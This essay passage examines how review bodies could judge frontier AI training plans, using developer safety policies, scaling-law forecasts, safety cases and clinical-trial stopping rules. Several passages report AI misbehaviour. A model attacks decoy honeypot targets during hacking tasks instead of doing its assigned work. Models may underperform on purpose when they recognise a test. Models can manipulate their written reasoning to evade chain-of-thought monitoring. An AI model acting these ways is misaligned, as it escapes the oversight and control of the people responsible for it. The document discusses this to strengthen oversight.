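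Companies that want numerical limits tend to base them on results they can count. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an xAI policy under which the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits are easy to check, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the honesty limit. Both limits also apply to deployment, so a model that failed both could stay in development.

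A fourth ground, *harm that outweighs the benefit*, lets reviewers consider what society would lose if they refused a project. Ethics boards already use a version of it. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to explain in each Risk Report "whether, and if so why" the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is more honest than pretending that the risk is zero. But a developer is likely to be optimistic about the benefits of its own model, and it receives much of the profit while strangers bear much of the risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, complained that the company had largely replaced hard barriers with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. That criticism is strongest when the same people write and judge the argument. An outside panel could apply the same test with less incentive to favor the developer.

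The last ground for refusal is that there is *a safer way to the same end*. European law on animal experiments requires scientists to use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, and the American reviewers of the two paused flu projects asked a similar question. For a training plan, the safer way might be a smaller model, less training in hacking, or the same run two months later on better-protected computers. Reviewers can refuse a plan on this ground if they find a safer alternative, without having to prove that the original would end badly.

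Whether a smaller or more specialised model could replace the proposed one depends on the goal, so it matters who defines it. A specialised model may be enough to help hospitals find flaws in their software, but no smaller model can be a substitute if the goal is to build the most capable general model in the world. Reviewers should therefore ask what the model is for before they ask about alternatives, and should not accept "staying ahead" as an answer.

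### What developers promise

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess risks before and during training and at deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which risks would be "intolerable". ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes their key promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

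The pledge covers development, so it applies before a model is finished. However, it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The phrase "cannot be applied" is also open to interpretation, since a company might say that its safeguards can be applied because they will be ready by the time training ends. Amazon signed the pledge, but its own policy had no condition for halting development when METR compared companies' policies in December 2025. METR's survey shows that other companies had turned the idea into rules in different ways.

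| Developer | When development should halt | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a Critical level and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | Whether specifying them is enough |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | What happens if another model already enables it |
| Microsoft | Microsoft finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Microsoft grades the risk itself |
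| G42 | The company cannot reach the level of security the model requires | Poor protection against misuse restricts only deployment |
| Magic | A model passes a score on a coding test before Magic's tests for dangerous abilities are ready | Magic checks the score at the end of a training run |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | When that is |
| Google DeepMind | No direct instruction to halt, but a list of examples of when further development is acceptable | The list is not complete |

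Magic's rule is worth copying because it makes an inability to measure danger a reason to stop, while most of the others require stopping only after somebody has found the danger. A review body could apply the same idea before pretraining by refusing to approve a run until the developer has tests ready for the abilities it expects the model to have.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy was among the firmest of its time. In it, the company publicly promised "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and said it would pause pretraining if its security was not good enough for the model. Axios reported that Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026.

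The current version commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have them safely under control, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches their standard. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause, which leaves it free to act but is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

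### When others already pose the danger

Anthropic bases the change on an argument about *marginal risk*, the danger that its own models add to the danger from everyone else's. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the others set the pace of AI development. The careful company loses influence and can no longer study the most advanced models, which may leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

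The argument is sound in some cases, and a review body that ignored existing models would stop some projects for no benefit. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives useful help with a certain kind of cyberattack. Refusing to train a second model with the same ability but better safeguards would protect hardly anyone, and it might do harm if customers kept using the unsafe one.

A difficulty arises when every developer justifies its model by how little risk it adds to what others have already created. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first dangerous model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and each similar model adds one percentage point. Five developers together create a 14% risk, and any one of them would lower it only to 13% by withdrawing. If all five stopped, the whole 14% would disappear, but their separate contributions add up to only five points, leaving nine unaccounted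 for. Each developer has calculated correctly, yet together they have justified a risk that none of them might have accepted alone.

The problem gets worse before training, because the rival models may not exist either. Two companies could each cite the other's plans as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with dangers "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a competitor's plan is avoidable if the competitor would drop it in return for a similar promise. Carlsmith describes the same problem between two countries, where rushing looks right only because the other side is rushing.

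OpenAI allows itself a narrower version of the argument. It may lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards better than the other developer's.

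These conditions rule out excuses based on rumours or future plans, and the last is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But it only requires OpenAI to keep a higher standard than one careless rival, so the most careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone. Five companies might also each make a change too small to increase the risk "meaningfully", but together increase it a great deal.

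Sometimes the marginal-risk argument is hidden in the definition of the danger. Meta's threshold covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that only matched a dangerous rival might never reach it. Google DeepMind's list of acceptable cases includes a model that is as secure as others with similar abilities. Anthropic's approach is more open about how much of the case depends on other companies. When it relies on marginal risk, it has to describe the competition, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

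Solving this problem requires collective action. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes to slow frontier AI development through joint action by the leading developers, along with government measures that would change their incentives and help to monitor them. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a step in that direction, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise, and would also release any other company that adopted the same condition.

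A review body can still accept marginal risk as a ground for approval without approving every run that cites it. It could allow comparisons only with models that already exist and that the developer cannot affect, such as those with weights anyone can download. It could also require an estimate of the total risk from all similar models, alongside the developer's own share. Before approving a run on this ground, it could ask the developer to state publicly which competitors would have to stop before the developer would stop too. If several developers named one another, they would have the start of an agreement to stop together.

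## Gathering evidence about a model that does not exist yet

When a review body asks a developer to forecast the dangerous abilities of its next model, there is no model to test yet. The developer can offer tests of its previous model, a forecast from a scaling law, results from small trial runs, expert opinion, and proof that its security and monitoring are ready. It can finish and test its security before training begins, but it can only estimate the new model's abilities.

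### Tests of the previous model

A new frontier model can usually do whatever the previous one could, and more. If the previous model could break into well-defended computers, reviewers should plan for a new one that can too. Old results are therefore strong evidence for requiring safeguards but weak evidence for leaving them out, because the new model may succeed at tasks the last one failed.

Testers struggle to find the upper limit of a model's abilities even when they can test the model directly. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research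 projects lasting several weeks, and the model's results looked roughly on trend. Someone reviewing the next training run would need to know whether the resulting model will also be on trend.

Some tests are also saturating, which means that models score so highly that the tests can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

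A perfect score can also mislead, because a reviewer cannot tell from it alone how much the model memorised or how far its ability goes beyond the test. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra still did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

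Which model the developer tested also matters. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. This argument did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the model's use, which METR (2026) considered weak because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

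A training review should test the strongest model the company has, whether or not customers can use it. Outsiders can seldom do this without the company's help. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to run a few tests itself.

### A scaling-law forecast, step by step

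A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts a larger model's loss from its size, its data and the computing power behind it. The simplest version uses computing power alone:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the number of training operations. E is the loss that would remain however long training went on, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer finds E, a and b by fitting the curve to its trial runs.

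Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations and first trains three small models. The numbers here are invented.

| Training operations | Loss | Drop from the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.50 | | Trial run |
| 10²² | 2.30 | 0.20 | Trial run |
| 10²³ | 2.14 | 0.16 | Trial run |
| 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.10 | Forecast |
| 10²⁶ | 1.83 | 0.08 | Forecast |

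In the trial runs, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.8 times as much as the one before (0.16 ÷ 0.20). The developer uses this ratio to estimate the next three drops and subtracts them from 2.14, the loss of the largest trial run, to forecast a loss of 1.83 for the full run. If the drops kept shrinking at this rate, the loss would never fall below 1.50. The fitted formula is loss = 1.5 + (C ÷ 10²¹)^(−0.097), where C is the amount of computing. The three trial runs together use about a thousandth of the computing needed for the full run.

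A real team would fit many more runs, because a small error in one trial run can cause a larger error in the forecast. If the third model's loss had been 2.15 instead of 2.14, the same method would have forecast 1.89, a change of 0.06. Reviewers should therefore ask for a forecast range and for the trial runs used to calculate it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example of predicting a model's performance from smaller models. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. These predictions were good except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI warned that other abilities were harder to predict. One example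 is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. In the invented example, the fall in loss from 2.14 to 1.83 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 16%, up from about 12%. Nobody can tell from this whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's computers.

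### From average error to particular skills

Researchers try to bridge this gap by forecasting first the loss on a particular task, then the score that usually goes with that loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained small models with about 1% of the computing power that two much larger models had used. They used them to predict both large models' accuracy to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

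Those results may make the method look more reliable than it is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

Another approach is to predict a model's abilities from its release date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used release dates to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict results on particular tests. After checking the method against 38 existing models, they forecast in February 2025 that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would fix 87% of the software faults in a test called SWE-bench Verified. The best published result by then was about 81%.

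An error of six percentage points can matter a great deal when the skill is rare and dangerous, though it hardly matters to someone planning a coding product. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts to break into a bank has about a 10% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries, but at 7% the chance is about 52%. None of these three studies forecast a dangerous skill from a training plan, and the first two dealt with pretraining, before any RL run had added to the model's abilities.

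### What small trial runs can show

Trial runs are better for comparing two plans than for predicting how one will turn out. A developer can train two small models, one with certain virology papers and one without, and test both to see whether the papers would teach a model something dangerous. It can also briefly train its previous full-size model with the planned RL and see which skills improve. Developers can try out new safeguards in trial runs too, as OpenAI did with its stricter controls in the smaller runs it continued during its August hold.

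Trial runs are most likely to mislead about skills that take many correct steps in a row. If an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the attack in only 0.6% of attempts (0.6¹⁰), and testers who try fifty times will probably see only failures. At 90% per step, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 95% it succeeds in 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like a sudden leap in the test results.

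Testers can get an earlier warning by scoring each step separately. The arithmetic is too simple for real attacks, in which a model can retry a step or get stuck on one it can't do. Some abilities may also really appear suddenly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

### Expert forecasts

Experts can consider things that no formula includes, such as a new training method, but they have sometimes badly underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with outstanding records gave it 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

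A later survey by the same institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most didn't expect it before 2030. Tests indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already managed it. A reviewer shouldn't treat "experts expect this in five years" as a safety margin, though two bad misses don't prove that experts always underestimate AI progress.

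Extrapolating from past trends can also underestimate a future model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A forecaster who assumed the older pace would expect a year's wait for progress that now takes about six months. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the danger even months ahead, and a pretraining decision has to look at least that far.

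A developer's own plans are neglected evidence of what its next model may be able to do. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company met this goal by its own measures. OpenAI now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can't reasonably promise customers a model that does a researcher's job while telling a review body that it expects only modest progress. Reviewers should therefore ask for the internal roadmap and the forecasts shown to investors, and compare them with the forecast in the training plan.

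### Proof that security and monitoring are ready

Security and monitoring can be ready before training, so reviewers should ask for test results for both and not accept a plan instead. For example, testers should already have tried to steal a set of weights and staged bad behaviour to see whether the monitors caught it.

A developer can use an older model to test the monitors intended for its next training run. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set models very hard hacking tasks with *honeypots*, decoy targets that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The developer could run Sol, or a model like it, under the new monitors. If the monitors missed the model's attacks, reviewers would have no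 reason to trust them with a more capable one.

A safeguard that worked once may also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. A single successful test before training would not reveal a gap that opened later, so a developer needs to repeat its tests.

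Monitoring can become less effective as models advance. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company can rely on this less and less. Advanced models can manipulate what they write, and some can finish complicated tasks without writing any reasoning. Reviewers should therefore ask how well monitoring works when it relies only on a model's actions.

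### Safety cases

A safety case can bring all this evidence together in one argument. Its main claim is that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For AI, the argument usually relies on some combination of reasons that the model can't do serious damage, that safeguards would stop it, and that it wouldn't do such damage even if it could.

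Anthropic set out the misalignment section of its August Risk Report in much this way, as eight numbered claims. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company hasn't noticed and that affects their behaviour in all areas. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its tests of the finished models.

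A developer could write much of that argument before training, because it already has the experience and the experiments and knows how it intends to train the model. It would lack only the tests of the finished model, but those are the only direct evidence about that model, so its claim would have to be weaker.

Anthropic has set a precedent for arguing about future models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe on their own initiative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this assessment to future models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument.

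A safety case written before training could start with a scope that sets the maximum computing power, describes the data and the RL tasks, and specifies which tools the model may use and who may use the model. The developer would then forecast each dangerous ability as a range and show that the safeguards are adequate for the top of that range. For example, if the developer expects the model to complete between 20% and 60% of a set of attacks, the safeguards must be adequate for a model that completes 60%.

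The case should also include *tripwires*, results during training that would show the forecast was wrong. For example, the developer might expect the model to complete 10% of the attacks halfway through training, and promise to halt the run if it completes 25%. Writing the number down in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

Expectations should be modest because, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make standardised claims that others can check. A safety case could therefore make guesses look like engineering results, but it would at least show reviewers which claims are guesses and let them compare its forecasts with what the finished model does.

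### When a model is safe because it is weak

The most useful outside check on such an argument so far came in October 2026, when three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

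This was a fairly light review of a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

When a review body decides whether to build the next model, the reason for the last model's low risk rating matters more than the rating itself. Developers train new models to be more capable, so a successful run removes the main thing that made the last model safe, which was its limited capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful aim, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02%. If the next model is just as well aligned and just as well guarded, but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 1%, which is fifty times higher. The true increase could be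 larger, because a more capable model might also be better at getting past the safeguards.

A reviewer should ask what would keep the risk low if the new model turned out much more capable than expected. If the developer can only answer that this is unlikely, the review body is relying entirely on the forecast of the model's capabilities.

### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic has already treated a forecast as enough reason to act. Its policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes or only expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

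The announcement sets a helpful precedent for reviewing models before they exist. A developer that declares a threshold met based on its own forecast can hardly object that forecasts are too speculative for a decision about pretraining.

Waiting for observed proof can also take months, long enough for a training run to finish. The August report covered models as they stood on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nearly four months after 15 July, and with extensive private data, METR still could not reach a firmer conclusion.

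Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing the acceleration, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. Even those who saw it were unsure what it showed, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. If a company announces a threshold early, outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone whether it did so out of caution or because it prefers talking about future models to admitting what its current ones have done.

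Review bodies could tighten the rules based on a forecast but require observations before loosening them. Developers would fairly object that mistaken forecasts might then leave them with unnecessary restrictions. To prevent this, review bodies could set a date for checking each forecast and decide in advance what result would lift the restriction.

### What to demand

Before a pretraining decision, a reviewer could ask for the following.

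| Evidence | Sign that it is inadequate |
|---|---|
| Tests of the developer's strongest existing model | The model scores near the maximum on every test, or the developer tested a weaker one |
| A scaling-law forecast with a range | The developer gives a single figure and doesn't list the runs behind it |
| A forecast for each dangerous skill | It covers only loss or average scores, or nobody has tried the method on an earlier model |
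| Trial runs using the planned data and RL tasks | Testers counted only completed tasks and ignored progress on individual steps |
| Expert forecasts and the developer's own roadmap | The training plan predicts less than the company tells its investors |
| Test results for security and monitoring | The developer describes future measures, or nobody has tried to defeat the current ones |
| A safety case with a scope and tripwires | The argument fails if the model is more capable than expected, or no result would halt the run |

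## Weighing the evidence and reaching a decision

All of this evidence will still leave gaps. Before members of a review body look at a particular plan, they should agree on what to do if the evidence is inconclusive and how many of them must support a decision.

### When nobody can tell

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Suppose a review body considers 100 training plans, 10 of them dangerous. The evidence clearly identifies half of the dangerous plans as dangerous and half of the harmless ones as harmless. Nobody can tell whether any of the other 50 is dangerous.

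If critics must prove danger, the review body stops 5 of the 10 dangerous plans and approves the other 5 along with all 90 harmless ones. If developers must prove safety, it approves 45 harmless plans and stops the other 45 along with all 10 dangerous ones. Moving the burden to developers prevents 5 more dangerous runs but blocks 45 harmless ones, so it is worth doing if a dangerous run does more than nine times as much damage as the loss of a harmless one. The change is clearly justified for runs that could contribute to thousands of deaths, but not for runs whose worst likely result is some embarrassing answers.

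The burden of proof also affects how hard people look for danger. A developer that may go ahead until someone proves the project is dangerous gains nothing by looking for danger, and outsiders can't look properly because the developer holds the models and the logs. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to expect AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that the project meets clear standards. But Carlsmith warns against very high standards, such as formal proof or near-universal agreement that the next step is safe, because waiting is also risky.

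Ethics boards accept less than proof of safety from applicants, and reviewers of training plans could do the same. When the evidence is inconclusive, they could also delay a plan and list what is missing instead of refusing it. Many of the 45 harmless plans might then go ahead a few months late.

### How many members must agree

People who read the same safety case can honestly disagree about it. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. A company looking for a lenient ethics board benefits from the same effect, since it needs only one approval.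 Frontier developers are in Austin's position, because any of them can train a dangerous model whatever the others decide.

In the mathematical version, each person estimates a project's value with a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a bad project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose several people, none of them greedy or biased, each estimate a project's value with a typical error of 1, and the true value is −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly approving it. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about half with four people and 58% with five.

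A veto creates the opposite problem. If every member must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and the committee rejects too many good projects. The table below shows the same model for a committee of five, where a bad project is worth −1 and a good one +1.

| Who must approve | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three members (a majority) | 3% | 97% |
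| A majority that includes the safety officer | 2% | 83% |
| Any four members | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five members | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote came close to the best possible result, but their calculation treats approving a bad project and rejecting a good one as equally bad. If approving a bad project is much worse, a committee should require four votes out of five. Requiring unanimity blocks more than half of the good projects, and members who knew that one doubt would stop a project might keep their doubts to themselves.

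Giving one member a veto here blocks about as many good projects as the four-vote rule but lets through seven times as many bad ones, because the decision depends on whether that one person is right. An officer's veto makes sense only if the officer is better informed or more independent than the rest of the committee, as a safety officer may well be.

All these figures hold only if members make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same misleading briefing from the developer, they effectively have one vote, and a bad project gets through 16% of the time under every rule in the table. Members should therefore write down their own estimates before they discuss the case, and at least one should have a source of evidence other than the developer's briefing.

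It also matters who gets a vote. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, anyone who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means is left out. If only frontier developers voted on whether to train a certain kind of model, for example, every voter would be an organisation that had already decided to build models like it.

A developer that can't organise a vote can correct for the curse by assuming it is the most optimistic of the group and asking whether it would still go ahead. In one version of the model, four people acting alone do best if each proceeds only when the project's value looks higher than +1, rather than higher than zero.

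One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession to argue that acting alone has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. History is also a poor guide to mistakes so large that nobody would be left to record them. The objection is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and unpopular research, but it gives little support to a developer that wants to start a dangerous training run against everybody else's advice.

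### Deciding in advance when to halt

A committee may also have to judge results that arrive while work is under way. Medical researchers have done this for decades, because a drug may prove so good or so harmful midway through a trial that continuing would be wrong. A data monitoring committee periodically reviews the results and recommends whether to continue. According to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, the committee usually has three to nine outside experts, including one or two statisticians, and the sponsor nearly always follows its advice.

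In one trial, for instance, doctors tested whether the drug AZT prevented mothers from passing HIV to their babies. They planned to enrol 636 pairs of mothers and babies. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The committee had to decide whether chance could explain that gap.

Statisticians measure such a gap with a *z-score*, which is the size of the gap divided by the typical size of a chance difference. If the drug does nothing, a single check of the data has a 5% chance of producing a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96. Someone who checks five times, at equal intervals, and stops whenever the z-score passes either threshold has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to look like a real one.

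Trial designers can correct for this by setting higher limits. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method starts with a very high limit and lowers it with each look at the data, in proportion to 1 ÷ √(number of the look). Stuart Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look. Both methods keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%.

| Look | False alarms so far, with a limit of 1.96 | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
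|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.413 | 2.040 |

The z-score in the AZT trial was 4.03, which is above every limit in the table except O'Brien and Fleming's first.

*Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers must choose their stopping limits before the trial starts. Otherwise they could pick a limit just above or below the result they already have. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, asks researchers to state who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop.

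The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a committee can disregard a warning. It tested whether drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also prevented sudden death. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that the investigators proposed to test only for benefit. The monitoring board also adopted a limit for harm, but chose not to know which group was taking the drugs. In September 1988 it saw 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 571 patients in one group and 3 among 576 in the other. The z-score was 3.43, and the limit would have been 3.22, but it was not yet in force. The board decided to continue regardless of which group was taking the drugs. By April 1989 the counts were 35 and 13, and the members asked which group was which. They were shocked to learn that the group with 35 was taking the drugs.

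The trial dropped two of its three drugs and continued with the third. For this second phase, the board allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for harm but only 2.5% for benefit, so it needed less evidence to conclude that the drug was dangerous than to conclude that it worked. The trial ended in 1991, after 15 deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 3 on placebo.

The University of Washington's lecturers conclude that boards should know which group is which, because members who don't know tend to rely on what they already believe. Reviewers of a training run should likewise see the raw results, not just an anonymous summary. They should also hear about the benefits. The American drug regulator's 2024 draft guidance advises monitoring committees not to judge safety data in isolation, according to King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*.

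### How strict the limits should be for a training run

Suppose testers measure a model's hacking ability at five equally spaced points in a training run and compare each result with the forecast in the safety case. Each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm, as it does in a drug trial. Wrongly ending a drug trial can leave doctors unsure for years whether a treatment works, but a training run can resume from a saved copy, so a false alarm may delay it by only a few days. Even if 14% of harmless runs were paused for three days each, the average delay would be less than half a day per harmless run.

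Missing a real danger does much more harm. Suppose the model is learning to hack quickly enough that its z-score at the first look will average 2.5. Testers would have a 71% chance of noticing at that look with a limit of 1.96, and a 2% chance with O'Brien and Fleming's limit of 4.562. With the higher limit, they would probably notice at the second look, when the average would have risen to about 3.5, but by then the model would have trained for another fifth of the run.

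Pocock's limits are a reasonable compromise, with a 53% chance of catching this model at the first look and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Pocock advised against using them in medicine, partly because they require larger trials. In one example with four looks, a trial needed 195 patients per group with Pocock-style limits, 168 with O'Brien–Fleming-style limits and 165 with no early looks. A developer can collect the extra data more easily, because it only has to give the model more test tasks.

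Very lenient limits have a drawback too, since engineers who have sat through many false alarms may start to ignore them. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of looks. Twenty looks at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 25% of the time, and a monitor that checked every half hour for three weeks, or about 1,000 times, would produce one in roughly half of all harmless runs. A developer could pause briefly when a result passes 1.96 and then repeat the test with fresh tasks. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 0.7% of harmless runs with five looks would face a longer stop.

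These methods correct only for chance. They won't help if a model recognises the tests and deliberately underperforms, or if the testers chose tasks that don't measure the danger.

### Does a delay reduce the total risk?

Delaying a run can make one developer's model safer while giving a less careful rival time to take the lead. A review body can compare the two effects with a simple sum:

total risk = (chance that the developer leads × risk from its model) + (chance that the rival leads × risk from the rival's model)

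In this invented example, training now carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, training after a two-month delay carries 1%, and the rival's model carries 3%. The rival has a 30% chance of leading if the developer trains now and a 40% chance if the developer waits.

- Train now: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 3% = 2.3%
- Delay: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%

The delay reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, even though it helps the rival. It would increase the risk only if it raised the rival's chance of leading above 65%, because at 65% the total is 0.35 × 1% + 0.65 × 3% = 2.3%, the same as without the delay.

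Reviewers will never know these inputs exactly, so they should find out how far off each one can be before the answer changes. The next table shows what happens when one input changes at a time.

| Input | Estimate | The delay stops paying if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of training now | 2% | Below about 1.3% |
| Risk of training after the delay | 1% | Above about 1.8% |
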